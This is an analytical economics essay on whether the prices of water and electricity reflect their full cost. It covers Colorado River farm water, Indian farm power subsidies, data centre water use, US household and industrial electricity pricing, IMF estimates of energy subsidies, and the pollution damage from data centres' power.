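The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental advocacy group, supported the study, and one of its staff co-wrote it. The study recommends a surcharge on federal water, a policy NRDC also campaigns for in *Rethinking the Price of Water in the West*. NRDC's involvement is a reason for caution about the recommendations. It matters less for the prices, most of which come from contracts, financial reports and published rates that others can check.

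### Why the water itself is free

Districts pay mostly for canals, pumps and upkeep. The agency that runs the Central Arizona Project buys water for $0.25 an acre-foot and charges about $228 to deliver it. It is allowed to charge only enough to recover its costs, so its price does not include the water's scarcity value.

Old water rights are part of the explanation. Farms often hold the oldest rights, which take priority in a shortage. Cities that grew later have sometimes had to buy rights from farms, according to Inside Climate News' *Colorado River Water Is Too Cheap, Particularly for Agricultural Users*. The federal government also built its water projects to help farmers and encourage settlement, so it did not want to charge what other buyers might have paid.

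Federal contracts kept the price of Central Valley Project water low for decades. The Reclamation Act of 1902 and later laws required the project's customers to repay the government's costs, but the government signed 40-year contracts at fixed rates. Upkeep eventually cost more than the customers were paying, and by 2006 they had repaid only about 21.5% of the project's capital costs. This is a subsidy in the strict sense, because taxpayers cover part of the cost of supply. Imperial, by contrast, bears the cost of running its own canal, and the main cost missing from its price is the water's scarcity value.

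That value has grown as the river's flow has fallen. When seven states divided the Colorado in 1922, officials relied on measurements from unusually wet years and assumed a flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year. Inside Climate News puts the average this century at about 12.5 million.

### What the water is worth elsewhere

We can estimate the scarcity value of water from what buyers pay users to give it up. Under a programme announced in 2022, the Bureau of Reclamation paid Imperial $777 for each acre-foot it conserved, or $82.4 million in all. It paid $400 an acre-foot to several other districts, including Coachella Valley. The bureau had supplied both Imperial and Coachella Valley with their water for free.

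Elizabeth Koebele, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Reno, told Inside Climate News that these payments are not for the water alone, because farmers also give up the crops they would have grown. That is a good answer to the complaint that farmers are selling free water at a huge profit, and the payments remain just as good a guide to scarcity value. A district that accepts $400 presumably values its last acre-foot at no more than that, crops included, and the government was willing to pay at least that much to keep the water in its reservoirs. But a government trying to keep its reservoirs from running dry may pay too much, especially when there are only a few large sellers.

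A second estimate comes from a University of California, Riverside, study of 462 federally funded projects on the Colorado River between 2004 and 2024 that cost about $1 billion in total. Danelski (2025) reports in *Farm conservation is an economical path to save river water* that new supplies such as reservoirs, wells and wastewater treatment cost more than $2,000 an acre-foot on average. The cheapest farm conservation cost $69.89 an acre-foot. Farm conservation averaged about $417, according to KSL's *Paying farmers proves most cost-effective way to conserve Colorado River, study says*.

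The $2,000 figure is the cost of creating more water. No city would pay that much if it could buy water from a farm for $417, so $2,000 is an upper limit on scarcity value where cities can make that purchase. A city with no canal to those farms, or no legal way to buy from them, may have to pay $2,000. For most of the lower basin, $400 to $800 seems a more reasonable estimate.

At $400 an acre-foot, the 4 million acre-feet that the five districts get free would be worth $1.6 billion a year. The districts could not sell it all at that price, because the price would fall well before they sold the last of it. The waste is also smaller than $1.6 billion, since much of the water already grows crops worth more than $400 an acre-foot.

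### Groundwater and Indian farm power

Farmers who pump groundwater often pay even less for the water itself. In most of the United States they pay only for the energy to lift it, as Bruno and Jessoe (2021) explain in *Missing Markets*. Pumping also has external costs, because it lowers the water table, so neighbours have to pump from deeper down, and near the coast it can draw in seawater. In California's Central Valley, heavy pumping has made the land sink. Garrison and colleagues report that the sinking has cut the capacity of one major canal by 60% and the first phase of repairs has cost about $325 million.

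Many farmers in India don't pay the full cost of energy either, because most states charge them little or nothing for the electricity that runs their pumps. These subsidies cost $14 billion in 2018, according to VoxDev's *Do India's farmers use too much water?* (2020). Ryan and Sudarshan (2020), in *Rationing the Commons*, found that despite low electricity prices, farmers in the state of Rajasthan use roughly the right amount of water on average.

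Rajasthan's farmers pay about 7% of the full cost of pumping, including the value of the water. However, the state supplies power to their pumps for only six hours a day, so they cannot pump as much as they want. Because no farmer received more than six hours, Ryan and Sudarshan could not observe the value of another hour directly. They estimated it by comparing farmers whose wells differed in depth because of local geology, since a pump raises less water from a deep well in the same time. Farmers whose wells were 187 feet deeper earned 13,000 rupees less in the dry season, about 14% of an average household's yearly income. Ryan and Sudarshan calculated from such differences that another hour of power would be worth nearly as much as its full cost.

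The result depends on how much weight future harvests get. Ryan and Sudarshan counted a rupee of profit next year as worth 0.90 rupees today. If they had given the future more weight, leaving water in the ground would have been worth more, and six hours would have looked too generous. Their finding also leaves open whether earlier pumping did harm. Water may be so valuable to these farmers now partly because past pumping left so little within reach.

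The ration still causes a lot of waste, because productive and unproductive farmers get the same six hours. If Rajasthan instead charged the full cost, about 13 times the present price, farmers would use about the same amount of water on average, but more of it would go to productive farms. The gain would be about 11,000 rupees per farmer each dry season, or 12% of a household's yearly income. But at least a quarter of farmers would be worse off even if the state returned the revenue to them.

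The Colorado works in a similar way. Imperial pays nothing for its water, but its entitlement limits it to about 3.1 million acre-feet a year. If a district uses its whole entitlement, the low price does not increase the total it takes, but it does encourage the district to keep growing low-value crops with water that a city or a vegetable grower would pay more for. Imperial has taken less than its limit in recent years, so a higher price might also reduce its total.

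### How farmers respond to price

A higher price will do little if farmers keep using the same amount of water. The best long-run evidence comes from the Pajaro Valley on California's central coast, where the water agency meters wells and charges for each acre-foot pumped. A landowner sued because everyone paid the same charge but only farms near the coast could buy recycled water from the agency. After the landowner won, the agency charged the coastal farms 21% more than the others for five years.

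*The Dynamic Impacts of Pricing Groundwater* (Bruno, Jessoe and Hanemann, 2023) compared the two groups before and after the change. The coastal farms cut their pumping by an average of 28 acre-feet a year, or 22%. The cut grew from about 18 acre-feet in the first year to about 36 in the fifth. Some farmland went out of use, and farmers moved towards strawberries and vegetables, which suggests they needed time to change what they grew. The result held when the researchers allowed for deliveries of recycled water. However, only 70 of the 624 properties faced the higher price, and the margin of error for the cut runs from about 5% to about 38%.

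Farmers in the Coachella Valley responded much less to price than those in the Pajaro Valley. Bruno and Jessoe used 17 years of monthly records from Coachella wells and found that a 1% rise in price cut pumping by only about 0.17%. In the Pajaro Valley, the same rise cut pumping by 0.86% in the first year and 1.97% in the fifth. The results differ partly because the Coachella study measured responses within months, when a farmer with date palms or citrus trees can do little except water them less.

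The range of estimates makes it hard to predict what a large price rise would do. Garrison and colleagues propose a federal surcharge of $50 an acre-foot, which would raise $300 million to $375 million a year on the lower Colorado. The surcharge would triple the price for a farmer who now pays $25 an acre-foot for delivery. Pumping would fall by about 17% if farmers responded as they did in Coachella, and by about 67% if each 1% rise in price cut use by 1%, the five-year average in Pajaro. Neither study observed a price increase that large.

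A regulator who relies on short-run evidence can also set the charge too high. The Pajaro agency wanted to cut pumping by 10%. Its charge would just meet that target if farmers responded as they did in the first year, but would overshoot it threefold if they responded as they did in the fifth. Farmers would then give up water worth more to them than its full cost.

The agency spends the money on recycled water, so farmers can see what they are paying for. This fits the view of Hanemann, a co-author of the study, that people will pay to cover a tangible cost but resist a charge for scarcity alone.

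### Return flows, food prices and land values

Some of the water that farms take drains back for others to use, so a farmer who installs drip irrigation may save the basin very little water. A scarcity charge should therefore apply only to the water a farm uses up. Nevada's Colorado River allocation already works this way, because the state gets credit for the treated water it returns. Nevada withdrew about 466,000 acre-feet in 2022, and its use after those credits averages about 208,000.

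The objection is weak for Imperial because runoff from its fields drains mostly to the Salton Sea, a salty lake with no outlet, not back to the Colorado. If Imperial used less water, more would stay in the river, although less would reach the lake. Somebody also has to make sure that the saved water is not then used for something else. Mehdi Nemati, one of the Riverside researchers, points out that nobody has a defined right to it.

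Charging farms more for water could make some food more expensive. Pajaro's growers could pass on very little of a local charge, because their crops sell on world markets. Farms there earn about $33,000 an acre, and those in the Coachella Valley about $8,300. If a field uses 4 acre-feet per acre, a charge of $100 an acre-foot would cost $400 an acre, which is about 1% of revenue in Pajaro and 5% in Coachella. A hay field that used 6 acre-feet per acre and earned $1,500 an acre would lose 40% of its revenue. The charge would therefore mostly reduce low-value crops such as hay. If enough farms stopped growing hay, milk and beef could cost more. If so, the present price of milk leaves out part of the cost of producing it. A government worried about poor families could give them money and still charge farms for the water.

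The landowners' own objection, that they already paid for the cheap water when they bought their land, is harder to answer. Suppose an acre comes with 5 acre-feet of water a year, priced at $100 per acre-foot below its scarcity value. The owner gains $500 a year, so at an interest rate of 5% a buyer would pay an extra $10,000 for the land. A surcharge of $100 per acre-foot would wipe out that $10,000, even for a farmer who paid it last year.

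This is a strong argument for compensation, but it doesn't change what the water is worth to a city. Letting farmers sell their water would encourage them to save it, as a surcharge would, but they would keep the $10,000. Bruno and Jessoe cite research in which land values rise substantially where water rights are well defined. They calculate that when California ordered cities to cut water use by 25% in 2015, trade with farms could have reduced the cost of complying in the Coachella district by 43%.

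### How much water data centres use

Data centres use water directly, mainly to cool computers, and indirectly through the power stations that supply them. Making chips also takes water, but most estimates leave it out. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, cites the most widely used estimate, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That estimate puts American data centres' direct consumption in 2023 at 17.4 billion gallons and their indirect consumption through power stations at 211 billion. The total is less than 1% of the country's water consumption.

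Newer estimates of direct use are somewhat higher. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts current use at 17 billion to 19 billion gallons a year. Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports that 472 large data centres use about 300 billion litres a year, three quarters of it to generate their electricity. The remaining quarter, about 20 billion gallons, is direct use.

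Company reports suggest a similar figure. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), another paper co-written by Shaolei Ren, collects data from twelve large operators that together withdrew about 14 billion gallons in 2024. These operators account for about 86% of the computing in the biggest technology companies' own data centres and 22% of that in data centres that rent out space. If the rest used water at the same rate, the two types of data centre withdrew about 27 billion gallons in total, of which about 21 billion evaporated. For 2030, the paper projects withdrawals of 80 billion to 150 billion gallons if water efficiency stays at its 2024 level, and about half that if it improves greatly.

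Some published figures conflict with these. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) puts consumption in seven states at 10.4 million acre-feet, nearly 15 times the Berkeley estimate for the whole country, including power stations. *US data centers tripled water use to 17 billion gallons* (Vance, 2026) attributes over 80% of the 17 billion gallons used in 2023 to electricity, whereas the Berkeley estimate for direct use alone is 17.4 billion gallons. Comparing figures requires checking whether they include power stations and whether they count all the water withdrawn or only what evaporates.

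Averages also hide large differences between sites. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) compiled records for 65 facilities around the world, mostly from Google and Microsoft. Withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons a day to 3.9 million. The median was 121,000 gallons, and the average was 436,000 because a few sites used far more than the rest.

### What city tariffs leave out

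City systems supply 97% of data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation. Their rates generally cover treatment, pipes and pumping, but not what the water would be worth to other users. California law makes it hard to add a charge for scarcity, because Proposition 218, which voters passed in 1996, requires property-related fees to match the service each property receives. The Pajaro charge met this test because it paid for new supplies.

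A single rate for everyone also doesn't account for how much water each user returns. Han and colleagues report that homes use up only 5 to 15% of the water they take and return most of the rest as wastewater, while data centres typically evaporate 70 to 90%. If a city returns its treated wastewater to the river, and an acre-foot is worth $1,000 to the next user, the scarcity charge per acre-foot delivered should be about $100 for a home that uses up 10% and $750 for a data centre that evaporates 75%. In a coastal city that sends its wastewater into the sea, both should pay the full $1,000.

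Cooley and Shimabuku cite an analysis that found two thirds of the data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress. They infer that water is not a major factor in where companies build. Low water prices may be one reason, but companies might choose the same sites even if prices reflected the full cost of water, if water is a small enough part of their costs.

### The cost of water at its full price

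We can test this by supposing that data centres paid $2,000 an acre-foot, the average cost of new supply in the Riverside study. In 2023 they used about 50 million gallons a day on site, or 56,000 acre-feet a year, which would cost $112 million at that price. This is 0.02% of the annual output of the industry that hosts data and websites, if that output is $544 billion. The output figure is uncertain, but if it were half as large, the share would still be only 0.04%.

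| Water counted | Acre-feet a year | Cost at $2,000 each | Share of $544 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, 2023 | 56,000 | $112 million | 0.02% |
| On site, 2024, scaled up from company reports | 83,500 | $167 million | 0.03% |
| On site and at power stations, 472 large data centres | 243,000 | $486 million | 0.09% |
| On site, highest projection for 2030 | 460,000 | $921 million | 0.17% |
| On site and at power stations, 2023 | 701,000 | $1.4 billion | 0.26% |

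These sums overstate the missing cost, because data centres already pay something for their water and $2,000 is a high price for most of the country, especially for power stations, which mostly use untreated water. The 2030 row also compares future water use with present output, though output will probably have grown by then.

Even in the last row, the full charge would raise the cost of computing by only about 0.25%. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1%, people would buy about 0.25% less computing. The price of water is therefore a poor argument that the country as a whole has far too much computing. It may still affect where companies build data centres and how they cool them, though saving water can mean using more electricity.

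At the same price of $2,000 an acre-foot, a farm using 4 acre-feet per acre would pay $8,000 an acre for water, nearly all of what Coachella's farms earn per acre. Imperial alone takes about 45 times as much water as all the country's data centres used on site in 2023. If cheap water has led to overproduction, hay grown in the desert is a much more likely example than computing.

### How one town can still run short

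A town can run out of water even when the national total used is small, because water is expensive to move and utilities must have enough capacity for the hottest day. A typical customer uses about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day. Han and colleagues estimate that for data centres the ratio is 3 to 10, and it can be much higher where a site needs water for cooling only in hot weather. Plans for a data centre in Wisconsin include a request for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity, but expected use is about 23,000 gallons on an average day.

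At that average, it would use about 26 acre-feet a year, which would cost $52,000 even at $2,000 an acre-foot. The capacity would cost far more. Han and colleagues' estimates imply that new capacity costs $10 to $40 for each gallon a day, so 700,000 gallons a day would cost $7 million to $28 million. Interest at 5% would be $350,000 to $1.4 million a year. Recovering this from the data centre alone, through a charge on the volume it uses, would require a price of at least $13,000 an acre-foot. A separate charge for peak capacity would be a more sensible way to recover the cost, and would give the company a reason to store water or use less on hot days.

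Many towns have little spare water treatment capacity. In the most recent national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 840,000 gallons a day beyond their peak demand. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing generally needs 500,000 to 2.5 million gallons a day if it cools by evaporation.

In Newton County, Georgia, a project proposed in 2025 asked for about 6 million gallons of water a day. A representative of the county's water authority said, "we just don't have the water." The same capacity could serve roughly 7,000 to 10,000 new homes, if each uses a third to half of an acre-foot a year and twice its daily average on the peak day. Han and colleagues also cite a projection that water rates will rise 33% over two years unless the county finds outside money for upgrades. Rates rise about 2% in a typical year.

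Data centres' share of that increase is hard to determine, because the upgrades would also serve other growth. The county's existing system could not supply the 6 million gallons. The request and the higher bills don't measure how much water data centres there use. But if existing customers pay for capacity that a new one needs, the new customer's price is too low.

Elsewhere, a technology company paid Leesburg, Virginia, $25 million for water and sewer improvements to secure about 640,000 gallons a day. Another project in Virginia needs roughly $300 million of work to supply 8 million gallons a day, and its operator will probably bear the cost. Both sums come to just under $40 per gallon of daily capacity, near the top of the range above.

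However, a company that pays for pipes does not always pay for the scarcity it causes. According to county records for a Virginia project that would grow to 8 million gallons of water a day, the expansion will limit the supply available to neighbouring places and impair their development. Unless the company also pays for a new source of water, those places will bear a cost that is not included in the price it pays.

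### The data that would settle it

The most useful data on each data centre would be its withdrawals, evaporation and peak-day use, its water contract, and the cost of its utility's next source of water. Anyone could then calculate whether the price covers the full cost. Cooley and Shimabuku could find both withdrawals and consumption for only 36 of their 65 sites, and operators did not consistently report how they cooled their computers. In *Analyst Notes* (2026), Trygve M. of USAFacts, which publishes government data, writes that federal and local figures on data centres' water use are not centralised.

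For farms, the largest gaps in the evidence are what individual farmers pay for water and how growers of hay and other low-value crops would respond to a big price rise over several years. Garrison and colleagues want states to publish the price and volume of every water purchase by districts that buy more than 1,000 acre-feet a year. Vance reports that some cities have agreed to restrict disclosure of how much water individual data centre operators use and what they pay, so a similar rule for data centres would have to override some existing contracts.

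## Whether electricity prices cover the full cost of supply

Paying the full price for water would add at most about a quarter of one per cent to the cost of computing. Electricity is a much larger expense for data centres, and its price can be too high or too low. A household in San Francisco probably pays far more than the full marginal cost of its electricity, while one in North Dakota may pay less.

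### How an electricity price goes wrong

Unpriced pollution makes electricity too cheap, while recovering the fixed cost of the grid through the charge for each kilowatt-hour makes it too expensive.

Suppose a utility serves 10,000 households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Its wires cost $6 million a year, and each extra kilowatt-hour costs it 4 cents to supply. To recover all its costs through a single charge per kilowatt-hour, it has to set the price at 10 cents. If pollution does 3 cents of harm per kilowatt-hour, the full marginal cost is 7 cents and the price is 3 cents too high. If pollution does 9 cents of harm, the price is 3 cents too low. At 6 cents of harm, the price happens to equal the full marginal cost.

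The utility could instead charge each household $50 a month for the wires and 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour. The cost of the wires would then no longer discourage households from worthwhile uses of power. But the 4-cent price would not include any of the cost of pollution, so households would use too much power unless the government taxed the pollution. A family in a one-room flat would also pay the same fixed charge as a family in a mansion.

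Because electricity is expensive to store, its marginal cost changes constantly, so a fixed price that is right on average is still wrong in most hours. In Texas between 2014 and 2016, the wholesale price averaged about $28 per megawatt-hour but ranged from minus $110 to $4,708. Prices can fall below zero because some power stations cannot easily shut down, and because wind farms earn a tax credit on each unit and will pay to keep generating. Only about 4% of American households had a rate that varied with time.

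*When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) models a planner who sets prices for peak and off-peak periods. In this model, letting prices vary can't make society as a whole worse off, because the planner could always choose the same price for both periods. Some consumers can still lose, such as people who have to use most of their power at the peak.

### What American households pay

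Borenstein and Bushnell studied how these errors add up in *Do Two Electricity Pricing Wrongs Make a Right?* (2022). They compared household rates across the United States with the full marginal cost of electricity in every hour from 2014 to 2016. A gift from Google to Borenstein's institute paid for part of the research.

They calculated the price by subtracting fixed monthly charges from what each utility earned from households, then dividing by the kilowatt-hours sold. They calculated the utility's own marginal cost from hourly wholesale prices, adding the cost of power lost as heat in local lines. These losses rise with the square of the flow, so about 8.9% of an extra kilowatt-hour is lost, compared with 6.2% of an average one.

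Pollution was harder to measure. For each hour, they added up the damage from the carbon dioxide, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles emitted by every large fossil-fuel power station. They then compared each hour with the same hour the day before to see how the damage changed with demand. This identifies the power stations that increase their output when people use more electricity, as the efficiency rule requires. They valued carbon dioxide at $50 a tonne, an estimate of the lasting damage from one more tonne, which economists call the social cost of carbon.

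On average, households paid 11.5 cents for an additional kilowatt-hour. Supplying it cost the utility 3.7 cents, and the unpriced pollution did 6.2 cents of harm. The full marginal cost was 9.9 cents, so the average price was about 1.6 cents too high. Rates were above the average full marginal cost in most of the country, but 39% of household sales were at rates below it.

The regional differences are much larger than the average gap:

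| Region, 2014–2016 | Average wholesale price per MWh | Pollution damage per extra MWh, low demand | Pollution damage per extra MWh, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $34 | $24 | $33 |
| Northeast | $41 | $20 | $41 |
| Texas | $28 | $48 | $36 |
| Southeast | $31 | $56 | $61 |
| Great Lakes | $35 | $84 | $78 |
| Upper Midwest | $26 | $114 | $84 |

Wholesale power in the upper Midwest was among the cheapest in the country, but its full marginal cost was very high because so much of it came from coal. Household prices were furthest below full marginal cost in parts of the Dakotas, Nebraska and Minnesota. California had one of the lowest full marginal costs and some of the highest prices. Nationally, a tenth of household electricity was sold for at least 2.8 cents less than its full marginal cost, and another tenth for at least 6.7 cents more.

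The effect of time of day also varies by region. In the Northeast, an extra unit of electricity did twice as much damage when demand was high. In the upper Midwest, it did about a quarter less at those times, probably because gas plants met more of the extra demand. A data centre that moved work from busy hours to quiet ones would have reduced pollution in the Northeast but increased it in the upper Midwest.

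### Two errors that offset each other

Borenstein and Bushnell estimate that wrong electricity prices wasted an average of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Prices included more than the utilities' own marginal cost but left out the cost of pollution, and these two errors mostly offset each other. The waste would have been 2.7 cents if utilities had charged only their own marginal cost and pollution had remained free, and 2.3 cents if there had been no pollution but prices had stayed the same. This is an example of the problem of the second best, in which correcting only one of two errors can make the outcome worse. A regulator who moved the cost of the wires into a monthly charge without taxing pollution would have increased the waste about fivefold.

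About three quarters of the waste came from setting the price at the wrong level, and the rest from not changing it by the hour. That split assumes households respond more strongly to a lasting price change than to an hourly one. If they respond equally to both, the share from the wrong level falls to around 60%. California's three big private utilities accounted for 31% of the waste but only 8% of the electricity.

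Californian households already pay too much for each unit of electricity, which weakens the case for passing a carbon price on to them. The case for charging power stations is unaffected, because a carbon price also gives grid operators a reason to run cleaner plants first. A state could charge the power stations and use the money to lower household rates. High rates also encourage people to install solar panels that cost society more than the power they replace. Spending on energy efficiency was highest on the coasts, where households already had too much reason to save.

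The average result depends heavily on the value assigned to carbon dioxide damage. At $50 a tonne, this damage made up 2 to 3 cents of the full cost of a kilowatt-hour in most regions. Doubling the value to $100 would add another 2 to 3 cents, more than the 1.6 cents by which the average price exceeded full cost. The average household would then have paid too little, though prices in California and much of the Northeast would still have been too high. The estimates also leave out methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines.

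Next 10 (2021), a report from a Californian research organisation, finds that household electricity prices in the state were two to three times the cost of supplying an extra unit. It suggests paying some of the fixed costs from sales or income taxes, or through a monthly charge that rises with income. The monthly charge would lower the price of each unit while charging poor families less than rich ones.

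Both the household price of electricity and its full marginal cost have changed since 2016. The average price, including fixed charges, has risen from 12.6 cents a kilowatt-hour to about 18 cents, and much of that rise is general inflation. Coal supplied about a third of American electricity in 2015, but the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), from the government's Energy Information Administration, forecasts 16% for 2026. Less coal means less harm from sulphur and fine particles, although coal plants may still meet much of the extra demand in some regions. The household price is probably still above the full marginal cost in most places if carbon is valued at around $50 a tonne.

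### Why factories and data centres are different

These findings do not carry over to large buyers, whose rates Borenstein and Bushnell did not study. The latest prices by type of customer come from EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026):

| Customers | Average price per kWh, August 2026 | Rise since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 18.16 cents | 3.4% |
| Commercial | 14.47 cents | 4.3% |
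| Industrial | 9.64 cents | 7.3% |

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2026) suggest that industrial buyers pay less because they are cheaper to serve and because states want to attract them. Supplying a factory at high voltage takes fewer local wires and loses less power on the way, and a price that is lower for that reason is not a subsidy. But a kilowatt-hour generated for a factory causes as much pollution as one generated for a home, and the factory pays much less towards the wires, so its price has a smaller markup to offset the pollution cost it leaves out.

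A rough calculation suggests this can reverse the result. Industrial prices rose by 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 19%, between 2019 and 2024, so they must have been about 6.8 cents in 2019. The average full marginal cost in 2014–2016 was 9.9 cents for households, or about 9 cents without the losses on local lines. On these figures, the average industrial buyer paid around 2 cents too little, while the average household paid 1.6 cents too much. The comparison is imprecise because the years differ and factories use power at different times and places from households.

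Official statistics class most data centres as commercial customers, along with shops and offices, so the average commercial price is a poor guide to what a very large site pays. Many large customers also pay a demand charge, which depends on the most power they draw at any moment in the month. Suppose a data centre pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and $15 a month for each kilowatt of its peak. A new computer that draws one kilowatt all month raises the peak by one kilowatt and uses 730 kilowatt-hours, which adds $58.80 to the bill, or about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But switching on an idle computer at night, when the site is below its peak, costs only 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity price relevant to deciding how much computing to build therefore differs from the one relevant to deciding how much to run on a given night.

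The full cost also depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. Borenstein and Bushnell left out the cost of new power stations, since using one more unit of electricity in a given hour does not require building any. Much of the country had too many power stations in 2014–2016. But a data centre may run for decades, and utilities may have to build new power stations to supply it. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) explains that once capacity is short, the cost of extra demand includes the cost of the new plant, minus the cost of any fuel the plant saves.

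The cost of new capacity is much lower per kilowatt-hour for a steady user. If one kilowatt of new capacity costs $120 a year after subtracting fuel savings, and the grid keeps 15% more capacity than it expects to need, serving one more kilowatt of demand costs $138 a year. A data centre that runs all year would spread this over 8,760 hours, adding about 1.6 cents to each kilowatt-hour. For an air conditioner that runs only in the 500 busiest hours, the same $138 would add about 28 cents. These figures don't show how new demand would affect other customers' bills.

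### Energy subsidies worldwide

Household electricity rates in the United States usually cover at least the cost of production and delivery. In many other countries, governments keep energy prices below that cost. *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares fuel and electricity prices in 170 countries with the prices that would cover all costs.

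The gap between a fuel's price and its full cost consists of explicit and implicit subsidies. Suppose a quantity of fuel costs $100 to supply and burning it does $60 of harm. If it sells for $80, the explicit subsidy is $20 and the implicit subsidy is $60. If a tax raises the price to $110, there is no explicit subsidy and the implicit subsidy is $50. For fuel that households buy, implicit subsidies also include any ordinary sales tax the government does not collect.

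Explicit subsidies came to $725 billion in 2024, or 0.6% of the world's output, and implicit subsidies to $6.7 trillion, or 5.8%. Local air pollution made up 39% of the combined total, and climate damage, valued at $85 a tonne of carbon dioxide, made up 32%. Traffic congestion, accidents and other costs of road use made up 16%.

Electricity accounts for roughly a third of explicit subsidies but only 3% of the combined total. The second share is small because Black and colleagues count pollution from power stations under the fuel burned, not under electricity. Coal accounts for 38% of the total, and half of that coal generates power. The cost missing from the price of coal-fired electricity is therefore about $1.4 trillion a year.

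Nearly two thirds of explicit subsidies are in the Middle East, North Africa, Europe and Central Asia, and only 3% are in North America. One such subsidy is in India, where farmers buy electricity for their pumps at less than its supply cost. The figures are less useful for judging American data centres, because Black and colleagues use the market price as the supply cost in countries with well-functioning energy markets. They would therefore not detect a utility's discount to one large customer.

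Explicit subsidies have probably grown since 2024. Many governments fix retail prices, so they spend more on subsidies when world prices rise. Explicit subsidies reached $1.4 trillion when prices surged in 2022, and the EIA expects oil to average $96 a barrel in 2026, up from $69 in 2025. The poorest fifth of households receive only 8 cents of each subsidy dollar, because richer households use more energy.

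### Whether unpriced damage is a subsidy

The much larger implicit figure is controversial because a government that lets a coal plant pollute has not paid the plant anything. Axios' *The staying power of fossil fuel subsidies* (2023) describes an earlier IMF total of $7 trillion as "a more abstract tally" than the explicit one. Black and colleagues accept that most people use the word "subsidy" only for explicit subsidies. They say they use "implicit subsidy" for convenience, and that readers may prefer to call it underpriced environmental cost.

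Their defence is that environmental costs are as real as supply costs, though more uncertain. They are right when the question is how much energy to use. A buyer who pays $20 less than the full cost will use too much, whether taxpayers cover the $20 or neighbours bear it as harm from air pollution.

The word "subsidy" is misleading when the question is about public money. A government that ends an explicit subsidy saves what it was spending, but ending an implicit subsidy means imposing a new tax, which would lead people to buy less of the taxed goods. Black and colleagues project that total subsidies would equal 7.2% of world output in 2035 without that change, but calculate that charging full prices everywhere would raise 3.3%. Including road congestion in a figure for fossil fuels is also awkward, because electric cars cause traffic jams too.

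Even counts of explicit subsidies differ. For fuel users, Black and colleagues at the IMF count only prices below supply cost, though they also include some tax breaks for fuel producers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also counts tax breaks for users, and reported a total of $1.1 trillion for 2023. If petrol costs $1 to supply and is taxed 30 cents when most fuels are taxed 50 cents, the OECD counts a subsidy of 20 cents and the IMF counts no explicit subsidy.

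Ending explicit subsidies would cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions by only 6% in 2035, mainly because coal receives almost none of them. Charging full prices would cut emissions by 46% and prevent about 1.1 million deaths from air pollution that year. Raising prices halfway to their full level would bring between two thirds and three quarters of the net benefit. In the earlier worked example, halving the missing cost likewise removes three quarters of the waste.

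### How much carbon has a price

Governments so far charge emitters for only a small part of the climate damage. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, about twice what it was ten years ago. If that is the average for emissions that carry a price, the average over all emissions is about $6 a tonne, compared with the IMF's estimate of $85 in damage per tonne.

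A carbon price of $21 per tonne leaves $64 of climate damage per tonne unpaid. That is 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for a coal plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, and about 2.6 cents for a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes. Carbon prices can also apply where households already pay more than the full cost of their electricity. This was true in California and the Northeast, the only parts of the United States with carbon prices on electricity when Borenstein and Bushnell wrote.

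### The gap by customer, hour and place

Electricity can be too cheap for some customers, hours or places and too expensive for others. Suppose a household pays 16 cents for one more kilowatt-hour and a large buyer pays a flat 9 cents. Generating it costs 5 cents in an ordinary hour and $1 in a shortage, and the pollution does 3 cents of harm in a cleaner region and 10 cents in a dirtier one.

| Place and hour | Full marginal cost | Household price | Large buyer's price |
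|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner region, ordinary hour | 8 cents | 8 cents too high | 1 cent too high |
| Dirtier region, ordinary hour | 15 cents | 1 cent too high | 6 cents too low |
| Cleaner region, shortage | 103 cents | 87 cents too low | 94 cents too low |
| Dirtier region, shortage | 110 cents | 94 cents too low | 101 cents too low |

If shortages last only 20 hours a year, they add about a fifth of a cent per kilowatt-hour to the average cost of supplying a data centre that runs constantly. They are therefore weak evidence that there is too much computing, but they matter a great deal for when it should happen. A 100-megawatt data centre in the cleaner region that paused for those 20 hours would save society about $2.1 million but cut its own bill by only $180,000. If the lost computing were worth $1 million, the operator would keep the data centre running, and society would be about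 $1.1 million worse off than if it had paused.

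## Pollution damage from the electricity data centres use

In the last example, pollution did 3 to 10 cents of harm per kilowatt-hour. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, puts the average for American data centres in 2025 at about 10 cents, or $98 per megawatt-hour. Most of that is climate damage, so the figure depends on the dollar value placed on the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. At a value the federal government used five years ago, the average would be about 4 cents.

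### Calculating the damage

Muller starts with a commercial list of about 2,800 operating data centres, which gives the power each site's computers use and its overhead for cooling and other equipment. A site with 10 megawatts of computers and 30% overhead could draw 13 megawatts. At 55% of capacity, the rate Muller assumes for every site, it would use about 63,000 megawatt-hours a year.

To work out the emissions, Muller divides the total emissions from each grid region's power stations by all the electricity generated there, including nuclear, wind and solar power. If the region emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the example site is responsible for about 25,000 tonnes. At Muller's main value of $190 a tonne, that is $4.8 million of damage a year.

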